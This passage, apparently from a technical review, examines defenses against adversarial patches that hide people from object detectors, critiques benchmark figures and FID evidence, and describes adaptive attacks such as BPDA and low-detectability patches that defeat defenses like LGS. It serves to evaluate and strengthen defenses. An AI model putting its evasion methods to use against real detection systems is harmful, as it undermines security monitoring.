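For the YOLO detectors, Feng and colleagues optimised the canary and the woodpecker only against the patch of Thys and colleagues, using 60 to 120 attacked images per detector. On pasted patches, the combined method's average F1 over the four YOLO detectors was 0.955 for that attack, 0.927 for TC-EGA and 0.907 for naturalistic patches. Most of the drop for naturalistic patches also occurs with TC-EGA, another attack not used in the optimisation, so a natural look accounts for at most about 0.02 of it.

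False alarms remain a practical problem, since the combined method raised them on 5.5% of clean images. If the rate were the same for video frames, a camera that checked one frame per second would raise about 200 false alarms an hour. The clean photographs contain no pasted or printed patches, so the 5.5% does not measure how the method handles ordinary pictures on clothing. Such pictures should cause few additional false alarms, because a harmless picture is not designed to disturb a canary.

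## Why natural-looking patches are harder to find

Each defense described so far was tested on its own mix of patches, patch sizes and detectors, so it is hard to tell whether a poor result reflects a weak defense or a hard test. Zheng and colleagues tested defenses of all these kinds in one set-up, and most of them undid a smaller share of the damage from natural-looking patches than from conspicuous ones. The raw scores exaggerate the difference, because the natural-looking patches did much less damage to begin with. Zheng and colleagues also disagree with the NAPGuard paper's explanation of why such patches are hard to find.

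### A common test for eleven defenses

The benchmark covers nine empirical defenses (SAC, PAD, Ad-YOLO, NAPGuard, LGS, Z-Mask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet) and two certified ones. Zheng and colleagues built its dataset, APDE (Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation). They made 88 patches by using eight attack methods against each of 11 detectors, and six more by using five other methods against one or two detectors each. They pasted each of the 94 patches into 1,000 photographs from the INRIA and COCO collections, for a total of 94,000 images. In the hiding attacks, every labelled person carries the patch. Each detector faces patches optimised against it, so the attacker knows its weights.

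Only 22 of the 94 patches come from GNAP or DM-NAP, 11 from each. According to Zheng and colleagues, all 22 follow the dog pictures in the two original papers, which for DM-NAP means a Pomeranian. The benchmark's conclusions about natural-looking patches are therefore based on two methods and one subject, dogs.

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 of their patches and took 540 frames with an iPhone 16 Pro, at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, at angles from −90 to 90 degrees and under five levels of light. The patches weakened as the camera moved away, with AP for people rising from about 60 to 85. Defenses did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera, where AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles, and they improved with more light. Defenses that worked on pasted patches generally worked on printed ones too, except for PAD. But the results are broken down by distance,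 light and angle, not by attack, so they do not show whether printed natural-looking patches evade defenses more often than printed noisy ones.

Zheng and colleagues report an average AP of 30.74 without a defense and about 76 with the best ones, but the first figure is too low to be an average over all eight main attacks. Their results without a defense for five of those attacks add up to 259.58, so the average over all eight would be 32.4 even if the other three had lowered AP to zero. The 30.74 seems to leave out the weaker patches, whereas the averages with a defense include them. If so, the best defenses improve AP by less than the two figures suggest.

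### How much of the damage each defense undid

Zheng and colleagues report results by attack for six of the defenses. The table shows AP@0.5 for people and, in brackets, the share of the damage that the defense undid. TC-EGA is the adversarial clothing texture.

| Defense | T-SEA | TC-EGA | Thys and colleagues | GNAP | DM-NAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.57 | 44.41 | 33.89 | 73.48 | 71.23 |
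| SAC | 48.79 (22%) | 58.75 (30%) | 52.37 (31%) | 73.47 (0%) | 71.42 (1%) |
| Ad-YOLO | 56.30 (35%) | 64.32 (41%) | 57.34 (40%) | 75.48 (10%) | 72.16 (4%) |
| NAPGuard | 79.21 (76%) | 68.20 (49%) | 74.36 (69%) | 81.26 (40%) | 74.01 (13%) |
| DIFFender | 47.58 (20%) | 59.98 (32%) | 51.59 (30%) | 67.51 (−31%) | 72.08 (4%) |
| NutNet | 68.03 (56%) | 80.16 (74%) | 72.32 (65%) | 80.50 (37%) | 81.32 (47%) |
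| PAD | 73.55 (66%) | 72.78 (59%) | 68.36 (59%) | 83.15 (50%) | 84.59 (62%) |

NAPGuard raised AP by 42.64 points under T-SEA but by only 7.78 under GNAP and 2.78 under DM-NAP. Zheng and colleagues conclude from these gains that defenses perform poorly against GNAP and DM-NAP. But GNAP had lowered the detectors' AP by only about 19 points, so a gain of 42 points was impossible. A detector protected by NAPGuard had a higher AP under GNAP (81.26) than under T-SEA (79.21).

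The share of damage undone corrects for this:

$$R=\frac{AP_{defended}-AP_{attacked}}{AP_{clean}-AP_{attacked}}$$

The 11 detectors averaged an AP of 92.70 on images without patches. For NAPGuard, $R$ is 42.64 / 56.13, or 76%, under T-SEA and 2.78 / 21.47, or 13%, under DM-NAP. This sixfold difference in $R$ is smaller than the fifteenfold difference between the numerators, but it is still large.

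The three defenses trained to find patches, SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard, were much less effective against natural-looking patches than against conspicuous ones. SAC undid about a quarter of the damage from conspicuous patches and almost none from natural-looking ones, which matches what Lin and colleagues found with YOLOv2. NutNet's effectiveness dropped less, and PAD did about as well against DM-NAP as against the conspicuous patches. PAD's image-quality signal probably helped, since Zheng and colleagues pasted these patches in digitally.

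Adding DIFFender lowered the detectors' AP by 5.97 points under GNAP and by 6.15 points on images without a patch, so it probably damaged harmless regions as it usually does and undid little of the patch's effect. The published code for DIFFender was incomplete, so Zheng and colleagues had to reconstruct part of the method, and their version may be weaker than the original.

However, using 92.70 as the target favours conspicuous patches. Removing a patch does not uncover the person behind it, and this matters more when the patch is weak. Zheng and colleagues did not test a control patch, but the supplement to *NAPGuard* shows how much the remaining occlusion can matter. In it, Wu, Wang and colleagues blacked out the regions that NAPGuard marked and ran YOLOv5 again. NAPGuard located one DM-NAP patch, an anime picture, with an AP of 99.04, yet blacking it out raised AP for people only from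 61.18 to 71.12. A small gain therefore does not prove that a defense missed the patch.

If perfect removal in Zheng and colleagues' test could restore AP only to 85, roughly the best score in the table, NAPGuard would have undone 88% of the recoverable damage under T-SEA, 68% under GNAP and 20% under DM-NAP. It would then be modestly weak against GNAP but still severely weak against DM-NAP. SAC gained nothing, so it fails whatever maximum AP is assumed.

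Zheng and colleagues also measured how well the marked regions matched the patches. They divided the number of correctly marked pixels across all images by the number of pixels that belonged to a patch or that the defense had marked. NAPGuard's overlap was 77% under T-SEA, 35% under DM-NAP and 11% under GNAP. SAC's was 21%, 1.3% and 0.07%. Both defenses therefore find natural-looking patches less well, whatever one assumes about recoverable damage. But NAPGuard marked GNAP patches less accurately than DM-NAP patches and still gained more AP against them, so the overlap does not predict the benefit to the detector.

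### Fine detail that resembles the surroundings

Wu, Wang and colleagues built NAPGuard on the idea that a natural-looking patch is hard to find because its fine detail resembles its surroundings. Their assumption that the harmful part of a patch lies in its high frequencies comes from earlier studies of adversarial examples that change every pixel.

Their direct evidence is a plot comparing the strength of each frequency in clean images, images with the patch by Thys and colleagues, and images with GNAP. The three kinds differ more at high frequencies than at low ones, and the GNAP images are closer to the clean ones than the Thys images are. The plot covers only one conspicuous attack and one natural-looking one, which is little evidence for a general claim about either kind.

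The success of NAPGuard's training method is indirect evidence that a mismatch in fine detail makes natural-looking patches harder to find. Training on sharpened images raised the average score for locating these patches from 52.90 to 90.91. It also raised the average for the four conspicuous attacks that were absent from training, though by less, from 64.84 to 86.94. This suggests that the mismatch is not a problem only for natural-looking patches.

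A simpler explanation is that sharpened copies add variety to the training data, which makes the detector less dependent on the patches it has seen. When Wu, Wang and colleagues added only the sharpened copies, without the loss that aligns the network's features, the score on DM-NAP rose from 54.48 to 91.14. The gain depends on the network. For natural-looking patches, the full method added 38 points with YOLOv5, 15.79 with YOLOv3 and 2.61 with the smaller YOLOv3-tiny. Wu, Wang and colleagues think YOLOv3-tiny is too small to benefit fully.

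A later measurement suggests that high frequencies are only part of what makes conspicuous patches stand out. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) used a wavelet transform, which measures detail at several scales by comparing neighbouring pixels, then neighbouring pairs of pixels, and so on up to blocks 32 pixels wide. They applied it to patches made with the method of Thys and colleagues, an adversarial clothing texture, and 16 random crops from the INRIA photographs. Both adversarial patterns had much stronger detail than the crops at the five finest scales. The patches resembled the crops only at the coarsest scale.

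A defense could therefore also look for unusual detail at medium scales, and a natural-looking patch would need ordinary detail at every scale to avoid detection. Zhang and colleagues did not measure GNAP or DM-NAP, so their results don't show whether those patches meet this requirement. Random crops of a street scene are also easy to distinguish from patches, since many of them show pavement or sky. A harmless picture shrunk to fit on a T-shirt might have strong detail at the same scales as a patch.

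Zheng and colleagues plotted the same kind of frequency histogram for five attacks and found little difference in the high frequencies between natural-looking and conspicuous patches. They got the same result with patches optimised against three other detectors. This evidence is broader than that of Wu, Wang and colleagues and counts against their explanation. But a histogram pools the whole image, so it doesn't show where the fine detail is. A patch detector works on small regions and could still use local differences that don't appear in the histogram.

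A researcher could test this explanation directly by removing the fine detail from a conspicuous patch and checking whether patch detectors start to miss it, or by adding fine detail to a natural-looking patch and checking whether they start to find it. Neither group reports such an experiment.

### Distance from the patches a defense has seen

Zheng and colleagues argue that natural-looking patches are hard to find because they follow a different data distribution from the patches that defenses know. They measured this with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard score for comparing two sets of images. The method passes every image through Inception, a network trained on ImageNet, and keeps 2,048 numbers that describe the image. It then summarises each set by the mean and covariance of these numbers. With means $\mu$ and $\nu$ and covariances $A$ and $B$, the distance is:

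$$FID=\lVert\mu-\nu\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\Big(A+B-2\big(A^{1/2}BA^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)$$

The first term compares the average image in each set, and the second compares how the images vary. Identical sets score 0.

On most detectors, the conspicuous, noisy patches were close to each other and far from the natural-looking ones. For patches optimised against Faster R-CNN, the FID between T-SEA and the patch by Thys and colleagues was 57, while T-SEA was 149 from GNAP and 155 from DM-NAP, which both look natural. A network trained on noisy patches would therefore learn one cluster of images and miss others far from it.

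The best support for this explanation comes from a conspicuous patch, the TC-EGA texture optimised against YOLOv2. It lies far from the other conspicuous patches, 163 from T-SEA and 142 from the patch by Thys and colleagues, and it also evades NAPGuard. With NAPGuard in front of YOLOv2, AP for people was 72.87 under T-SEA, 68.44 under the patch by Thys and colleagues, 55.92 under DM-NAP and 47.48 under TC-EGA. These scores also depend on how much damage each patch did, but they suggest that a patch can be hard to find because it is unfamiliar, even if it doesn't look natural.

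The distances to clean images fit the explanation less well:

| Patch optimised against | T-SEA | Thys and colleagues | TC-EGA | GNAP | DM-NAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDETR | 94 | 102 | 111 | 112 | 108 |
| Faster R-CNN | 102 | 91 | 127 | 159 | 156 |
| YOLOv2 | 68 | 101 | 199 | 100 | 198 |

By Zheng and colleagues' FID scores, GNAP and DM-NAP are farther from clean images than T-SEA is on all three detectors. A defense that learned only what clean images look like, such as NutNet, should therefore detect GNAP and DM-NAP more easily than T-SEA. But NutNet undid 56% of the damage under T-SEA, 37% under GNAP and 47% under DM-NAP. Zheng and colleagues apply their explanation to both trained patch detectors and defenses that use generative models, but the FID scores support it only for the trained detectors.

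### Whether FID can be trusted here

*Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance* (2020) quotes a recommendation from FID's developers to use more than 2,048 images. Zheng and colleagues do not state how many they used, but APDE has only 1,000 images per patch. With 1,000 images, the covariance matrix of FID's 2,048 image features has a rank of at most 999, so it shows no variation in more than half of the directions.

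Using too few images also increases the score. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022), one comparison on a dataset of faces gave 11.65 with 5,000 images from each side, 8.31 with 10,000 and 5.30 with 50,000, although only the number of images changed. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) reports that the score changes linearly with 1/N, where N is the number of images. Extending that line to 1,000 images would give a score of about 40 on the faces, nearly all of it error, though this estimate is rough because 1,000 is far outside the measured range.

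The error can change the ranking because it varies with the images. The 2019 paper shows two image generators of identical design whose ranking reverses as N grows. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, prove that for normally distributed data, the worst-case error of the usual estimate grows with $d^2/n$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of images. They also cite a constructed example with 2,048 features in which even 50,000 samples consistently give the wrong order.

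Small differences, such as that between 94 and 112 on DDETR, could therefore be mostly error, but one as large as that between 68 and 198 on YOLOv2 is probably real. Zheng and colleagues could have reduced the doubt with a related score, the Kernel Inception Distance. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) introduced this score, and its estimates are unbiased even for small sets.

There is only one GNAP patch for each detector, so a set of 1,000 GNAP images shows the same dog 1,000 times. The FID between that set and the T-SEA set compares two individual patches on various backgrounds, so even with more images it would be weak evidence of how GNAP patches in general are distributed. Inception was also trained to recognise ImageNet's classes, which include the Pomeranian and many other dog breeds. It may separate GNAP and DM-NAP from the others simply because they show a dog, whether or not a patch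 detector would use that difference.

### Retraining on natural-looking patches

If unfamiliarity is the problem, training on natural-looking patches should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on APDE and remeasured AP for people. Under DM-NAP, for example, AP with NAPGuard rose from 71.37 to 85.71. The table shows the scores after retraining, with the gain in points in brackets.

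| Attack | SAC | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 71.61 (+19.79) | 72.47 (+5.86) | 86.31 (+2.70) |
| TC-EGA | 71.36 (+13.20) | 70.91 (+7.42) | 85.30 (+16.79) |
| Thys and colleagues | 73.29 (+16.76) | 72.07 (+6.53) | 85.10 (+6.65) |
| GNAP | 76.86 (+6.83) | 78.52 (+5.58) | 85.42 (+6.46) |
| DM-NAP | 76.48 (+7.98) | 76.83 (+7.57) | 85.71 (+14.34) |
| AdvCloak (held out) | 71.29 (+67.12) | 22.36 (+4.07) | 73.16 (+20.95) |
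| AdvTshirt (held out) | 64.47 (+30.20) | 37.53 (+29.34) | 70.89 (+20.68) |

After retraining, NAPGuard scored between 85.10 and 86.31 on all five attacks in its training data, whether or not the patches looked natural. So natural-looking patches contain features that a network can learn to detect. This is stronger evidence than the FID scores are that the difficulty comes from the defense's training data. SAC's gain of 8 points against DM-NAP also suggests that SAC can learn more than Lin and colleagues' retraining indicated.

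The average gain over the whole table is 15.09 points, the figure Zheng and colleagues give in their abstract. Much of it comes from SAC's recovery against AdvCloak. The average gain on GNAP and DM-NAP alone is about 8 points.

The same natural-looking patches probably appeared in both the training and test data for the retrained defenses. Zheng and colleagues put 56,400 images in the training set and 37,600 in the test set. Each patch has 1,000 images, so 56,400 is not a whole number of patches, and at least one patch must appear in both sets. If they split every patch's images between the two sets, a network could have memorized the 22 dog pictures.

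Zheng and colleagues tested the retrained NAPGuard on AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, two attacks they had kept out of the training set. Both produce conspicuous patches, optimised without an image generator. NAPGuard scored 73.16 and 70.89 on them, 12 to 15 points below its scores on the attacks it had trained on. The experiment shows that retraining helps with new conspicuous patches, but it doesn't show whether a defense trained on GNAP would find patches from a generator absent from its training data.

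The GAP dataset is closer to such a test than it appears from its headline scores. According to its supplement, the training set contained only seven of the 25 patches, five from T-SEA and two GNAP dogs. The other 18, including all the diffusion-model patches from DM-NAP, appeared only in the test set. NAPGuard scored 98.66 at locating the DM-NAP patches, though the only natural-looking patches it had trained on were the two GAN-generated dogs. Its lowest score on a natural-looking patch was 68.17, for a GNAP penguin, so in that test a new subject from a familiar generator was harder than a new generator.

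NAPGuard, trained on GAP, did not repeat this success on APDE. Its detections overlapped only 35% with DM-NAP patches and 11% with GNAP patches, even though the GNAP patches showed a dog, as did its two training examples. An unfamiliar generator cannot explain the failure on GNAP.

Differences in the scenes may explain more. In GAP, Wu, Wang and colleagues pasted the natural-looking patches only onto INRIA's pedestrian photographs, at a larger scale than most of the conspicuous patches (0.2 compared with 0.15). In APDE, at least 712 of the 1,000 photographs for each hiding patch must come from the more varied COCO collection, because the INRIA test set has only 288. A detector that finds a patch that looks like a dog on a pedestrian in one kind of photograph may miss a similar patch in another. Training on APDE without any DM-NAP patches, then testing on those patches in both collections,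 would separate the effect of the generator from that of the scene.

### A limit on any test of appearance

Better training data cannot help beyond a certain point if adversarial and harmless pictures overlap. Suppose a defense examines pictures and raises an alarm for some of them. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial pictures it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless pictures it flags. If $P$ is the distribution of adversarial pictures and $Q$ that of harmless ones, then for every possible defense:

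$$TPR-FPR\ \le\ TV(P,Q)=\max_S\,\lvert P(S)-Q(S)\rvert$$

$TV$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set $S$ of pictures. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The inequality follows because the pictures a defense flags are one such set. At a distance of 0.3, a defense that flags 1% of harmless pictures can catch at most 31% of adversarial ones. Catching 90% at the same false alarm rate requires a distance of at least 0.89.

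An invented example shows what this means for a defense that sorts pictures by detail and colour:

| Kind of picture | Share of harmless pictures | Share of adversarial pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Little fine detail | 70% | 40% |
| Much fine detail | 29% | 50% |
| Much fine detail and clashing colours | 1% | 10% |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences, (30 + 21 + 9) / 2 = 30 points, or 0.3. A defense that flags the last two kinds reaches the limit, since it catches 60% of adversarial pictures and flags 30% of harmless ones, a gap of 30 points. A defense limited to 1% false alarms can flag only the last kind. It catches 10% of adversarial pictures, far below the 31% that the limit would allow.

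Nobody has measured this distance for natural-looking patches, and it cannot be calculated from FID scores. A patch detector's results would give a lower bound: if a detector catches 80% of patches and flags 5% of harmless pictures, the distance is at least 0.75. Calculating this bound requires the false-alarm rate on ordinary printed pictures, which the developers of these defenses have not published. A high score on a fixed set of patches proves little, since a defense that has memorised 22 dog pictures can separate them almost perfectly from all others. The limit matters when the attacker makes a new patch each time.

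The distance also depends on what the defense measures. Two sets of pictures may be nearly indistinguishable by entropy or sharpness but have completely different effects on a person detector. If every adversarial picture hid the wearer and no harmless picture did, the distance would be 1 for a defense that tried each picture on the detector, however natural the patches looked. Real pictures don't separate this cleanly, because Wang and colleagues' harmless control picture also hid some people. Still, defenses that test a region's effect on the model have more potential to tell adversarial pictures from harmless ones than defenses that judge only its appearance.

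## Attacks designed against the defense

In most of the tests so far, the attackers optimised their patches against an undefended model. An attacker who knows about a defense would include it in the optimisation. If $D_r$ is the defense and $r$ stands for any random choices it makes, the objective for an adaptive attack is:

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,r}\big[\,L\big(f(D_r(A(x,\delta,t)))\big)\,\big]$$

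The attacker uses the usual objective, except that the patched image passes through the defense before it reaches the model $f$. If the defense raises an alarm instead of altering the image, the attacker adds a penalty that grows as an alarm becomes more likely.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A failed adaptive attack doesn't by itself show that the defense is strong, because the attacker may have searched badly.

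### Steps without useful gradients

The attacker's search relies on gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would change the loss. Athalye and colleagues call gradients obfuscated when a defense's design makes them missing or misleading. The usual search then stalls, so the defense looks robust even though inputs that fool it still exist.

One cause is a step such as a threshold that blacks out every pixel above a certain sharpness. A tiny change to the image almost never changes the outcome of the threshold, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues get around this by running the defense as it is to compute the output, but replacing the troublesome step with a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. They call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Many defenses $g$ change the image only a little, and the simplest approximation is then to pretend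 that $g$ does nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

For example, if a defense rounds brightness to the nearest multiple of 10, a pixel with brightness 123 becomes 120. The true gradient is zero because a slightly different value, such as 123.1, also rounds to 120. BPDA takes the model's gradient at 120 and uses it to adjust the pixel at 123. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps, but the errors are usually small enough for it to succeed.

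When a defense is randomized, the gradient from one run may not suit the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. This technique, called Expectation Over Transformation, also helps patches work from different viewing angles. Defenses that run a network many times in sequence can make the gradient vanish or explode. For these defenses, Athalye and colleagues rewrite the input in terms of other variables, chosen so that the attacker doesn't have to compute gradients through the whole sequence.

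They applied these methods to nine defenses from one machine-learning conference, all meant to resist small changes to every pixel. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Under the new attacks, six of these kept 0% to 9% accuracy, and the seventh kept 55%. The other two defenses used adversarial training and kept 47% and 15%.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack is not working properly. An attack that uses gradients should do better than one without access to them, and success should rise with the attacker's freedom until it reaches 100% when there is no limit. For a patch, one could check that the attack succeeds when the patch is enlarged to cover the whole person. An adaptive attacker can always use an ordinary patch, so if an adaptive patch does less damage than an ordinary one, the search for it was poor.

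### Breaking LGS and digital watermarking

*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) tests two patch defenses for classifiers against attacks designed to defeat them. Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) darkens regions with sharp texture, and digital watermarking masks regions that strongly influence the classifier's loss. Chiang and colleagues first attacked each classifier without accounting for the defense, and roughly reproduced the accuracy its developers had reported. They then attacked again, taking the defense into account.

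The attack on digital watermarking used BPDA, treating the defense as if it did nothing when computing gradients. The attack on LGS computed gradients through the defense's darkening step, which gave enough information even though LGS also contains thresholds without useful gradients. The figures are percentages of ImageNet images classified correctly.

| Defense | Attack | 42 × 42 pixels | 52 × 52 pixels | 60 × 60 pixels |
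|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | Ignores the defense | 78 | 75 | 71 |
| LGS | Includes the defense | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| Digital watermarking | Ignores the defense | 56 | 49 | 45 |
| Digital watermarking | Includes the defense | 13 | 8 | 5 |

LGS scored about 20 points higher than digital watermarking in the ordinary test, but the two were almost equally weak in the adaptive one. The comparison is rough because the defenses protected different classifiers, but the fall from 78% to 14% was measured within a single set-up. Naseer and colleagues had claimed that LGS resists BPDA, so developers who test their own defense adaptively can still miss an attack that works.

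Chiang and colleagues confined the patch to a corner of the image but did not restrict its appearance. A patch therefore doesn't need to look natural to defeat LGS, because an attacker who knows how the defense works can use arbitrary pixels. These results led Chiang and colleagues to develop a certified defense.

### A patch built to escape patch detectors

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2021), in *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*, designed a patch to evade trained patch detectors in general, without including any particular one in the optimisation. They assumed that small patches with textures similar to the original image are hard to detect, and added both properties to the objective of their Low-Detectable Adversarial Patch (LDAP):

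$$\min_{M,t}\ L_{attack}(I+t\odot M)+\lambda_1L_{area}(M)+\lambda_2L_{texture}(t)$$

Here $I$ is the photograph, $M$ is a mask marking where the patches are, and $t$ is their texture. The mask consists of up to ten rectangles, whose soft edges let the search move, shrink or remove them gradually. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ rise during the search, so the patches become smaller and blend in more.

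To measure how easy each attack is to detect, Zhu and colleagues trained a small classifier to distinguish patched photographs from clean ones, using 500 of each. The defender therefore acted after the attacker and knew what the patches looked like. The table shows results for attacks that make a detector miss a person or assign the wrong class. UPC (Universal Physical Camouflage) puts patterns on seven parts of the body. In each cell, the first figure is the average share of the person's area that the patches needed to cover, and the second is the classifier's accuracy, both in percent. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

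| Detector under attack | Thys and colleagues' patch | UPC | LDAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 18.57 / 87.5 | 10.12 / 89.8 | 9.36 / 73.1 |
| Mask R-CNN | 21.01 / 88.9 | 11.40 / 91.4 | 9.70 / 71.1 |
| SSD | 7.17 / 78.4 | 8.61 / 92.0 | 6.39 / 76.6 |
| YOLOv3 | 8.17 / 75.0 | 5.74 / 85.3 | 5.61 / 62.5 |

On YOLOv3, the classifier was 23 points less accurate on LDAP than on UPC, although the two attacks covered almost the same area, so size alone doesn't explain the results. Matching the texture probably made much of the difference, but the two attacks also place their patches differently. On SSD, LDAP was only slightly harder to detect than the patch of Thys and colleagues.

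The test sets contain equal numbers of patched and clean images, so the classifier's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate equals twice its accuracy minus one. For LDAP on YOLOv3, this difference is only 25 points. If the classifier flagged 10% of clean photographs, for example, it caught 35% of the patched ones.

LDAP works on digital images and optimises the patches for each photograph, so these results do not show that a printed patch could blend in as well. LDAP is also not strictly an adaptive attack, because its objective does not include the patch detector. An attacker who included the detector could probably lower its accuracy further.

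### Adaptive tests by the developers of defenses

For SentiNet, Chou and colleagues report a 10% success rate for patches optimised against both the classifier and Grad-CAM. This is an average over 40 patches, whereas an attacker would use only the best one. However, they describe the variation between patches as slight, so the best patch probably did not do much better.

Chou and colleagues also tried to make Grad-CAM highlight a region away from the patch. They could produce almost any map by changing every pixel of the image, but changes confined to one region affected the map only near it. This is good evidence that a patch cannot easily make SentiNet's map highlight a different region.

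Chou and colleagues did not attack some other parts of SentiNet. For example, a patch might contain an area that looks like a second class, causing SentiNet to cut out only part of the patch. They argue that such a patch would be hard or impossible to make, and leave the question to other researchers. They also tested the parts separately, whereas a real attacker only needs to avoid triggering the final alarm. A patch that slightly weakens several steps might succeed even when an attack on a single step fails.

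Chen and colleagues attacked Jujutsu in two ways. To evade detection, they optimised a patch to fool the classifier and to have little influence according to the saliency map:

$$\delta=\arg\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,l}\big[\log P(y^{adv}\mid x')-\beta\,\lVert \hat M_j^{*}(x)\rVert_2^2\big]$$

Here $x'$ is the patched image, $l$ the position of the patch, $y^{adv}$ the class the attacker wants, and $\hat M_j^{*}$ the part of the saliency map that the patch covers. Jujutsu reduced the attack success rate, averaged over four datasets, from 99% to 4.9%. Chen and colleagues explain that a patch cannot both dominate the answer and have little influence on it.

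The argument is plausible, but the attack was much weaker than it could have been. Computing the saliency map at every step is slow, so Chen and colleagues averaged it over 5 noisy copies of the image instead of 50. They also ran only 2 million steps (200 images, 500 steps per image and 20 passes through the images), while their standard attack ran up to 60 million (2,000 images, 1,000 steps per image and 30 passes). One patch still took about 18 days, and they estimated that the standard number of steps would take 540 days.

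Jujutsu missed only about 4% of ordinary patches on average, so the adaptive attack did little better than an attack that ignored the defense. To show that the trade-off caused the failure, Chen and colleagues could have run the same short search with $\beta$ set to zero. If the resulting patch had fooled the undefended classifier nearly every time, the short search would not explain the failure.

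Their other attack shows how much weaker a defense can look under an adaptive test. Jujutsu can replace only part of the suspect region, which reduces false alarms. With half the region replaced, it detected over 91% of ordinary patches and raised false alarms on less than 0.5% of clean images. When Chen and colleagues optimised patches to work with a random half of their pixels missing, the attack's success rate was between 28% and about 60%, depending on the dataset. With three quarters missing, it was near zero. They did not test replacing the entire region because they reasoned that nothing of the patch would remain, which is true only if Jujutsu's box covers the whole patch.

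Ma and colleagues tested DisPatch against an attacker who knows both the detector and the defense but cannot modify either. They added a term to two attacks, GNAP and the method of Thys and colleagues, to reward patches that DisPatch's diffusion model changes little. With DisPatch, mAP stayed above 90 against the adapted Thys patches and above 84 against the adapted GNAP patches. DisPatch had reached 90.3 and 84.0 on YOLOv3 against the ordinary versions, so the attacker gained little. The added term weakened the patches, which may reflect a real trade-off between fooling the detector and getting past the defense, but the attack may also have put too much weight on that term.

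### Adaptive attacks on nine defenses

Zheng and colleagues ran adaptive attacks against the empirical defenses in their benchmark. For SAC, Z-Mask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet, they repeated the attacks that each defense's developers had published. They designed their own attacks for the other four.

| Defense | Adaptive attack | Outcome | Explanation by Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Its developers' attack | Easily bypassed | – |
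| Ad-YOLO, NAPGuard | Defense's output added to the loss | Vulnerable | Gradients are available |
| LGS | Smoothness added to the loss | Easily bypassed | Only some patches have sharp texture |
| NutNet | Its developers' attack | More vulnerable than DIFFender | No randomness |
| DIFFender | Its developers' attack | Relatively robust | Randomness hinders the search |
| PAD | Patch made to match its surroundings | Largely unaffected | Complex model hinders the search |
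| Jedi, Z-Mask | Their developers' attacks | Relatively robust | Evasion weakens the patch |

SAC appeared robust in its developers' adaptive tests but was vulnerable in the benchmark, despite being trained on inputs optimised against it. NAPGuard was also vulnerable, although Wu, Wang and colleagues built it specifically for natural-looking patches.

Among the robust defenses, average AP against ordinary patches was 76.53 with NutNet and 76.12 with PAD, but only 58.85 with Jedi, 56.71 with Z-Mask and 56.23 with DIFFender. An adaptive attack can undo only the protection a defense provides, so there was less to undo with Jedi, Z-Mask and DIFFender than with NutNet.

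### Hard to optimise against or hard to evade

PAD's result is the weakest evidence of robustness. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of computing gradients through SAM, PAD's segmentation network. Athalye and colleagues warn that a search can fail for lack of gradients even when a successful patch exists. Zheng and colleagues avoided SAM instead of approximating the missing gradients, and constrained the patch to be consistent with its surroundings in content and image quality.

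That constraint may even have helped PAD. Its published formulas favour windows that share the most information with their neighbours, so if the code follows the formulas, PAD would be more likely to mark a patch that is more consistent with its surroundings. A stronger test would attack PAD as a whole, using an approximation such as BPDA for the steps without gradients.

DIFFender's case is more mixed, because the attacker cannot know which random numbers the defense will use on a given image. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), which concerns attacks that change every pixel, argues that averaging over random draws is closer to a transfer attack, since the attacker optimises for the average draw but the defense uses a particular one. The averaged gradient matched the best direction for a given draw only slightly better than a gradient from a different draw did.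 An attack that averages may thus underestimate what an attacker who knew the random numbers could do, but keeping them secret does give the defender some protection.

Published attacks on diffusion-based defenses have often been too weak. *ADBM* (2024) finds that earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure, which adds noise to the whole image and then removes it, were insufficient. Computing gradients through dozens of denoising steps takes so much memory that evaluators had relied on approximations. The paper recommends computing the full gradient with a memory-saving method, averaging over many random draws, and running the attack for many steps.

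Computing the gradient through an entire diffusion defense takes a lot of computing power. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this in a small experiment on a weaker defense, which had few enough steps (nine) to make it possible. After 100 iterations, the estimated worst-case accuracy was 14.1%. The attack took two days on two A100 graphics processors, at 16 images per processor per day. The estimate is rough, since 14.1% of those 64 images is only nine. Still, the result shows that a diffusion model's randomness does not make it safe from an attacker with enough computing power.

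These three studies concern changes to the whole image, and their results may not carry over to patches. An attacker may also need to evade only the step in which DIFFender locates the patch. That step takes six one-step predictions, so attacking it should take much less computation than attacking a full denoising sequence. Kang and colleagues' attack, which Zheng and colleagues repeated, therefore does not establish how robust DIFFender is.

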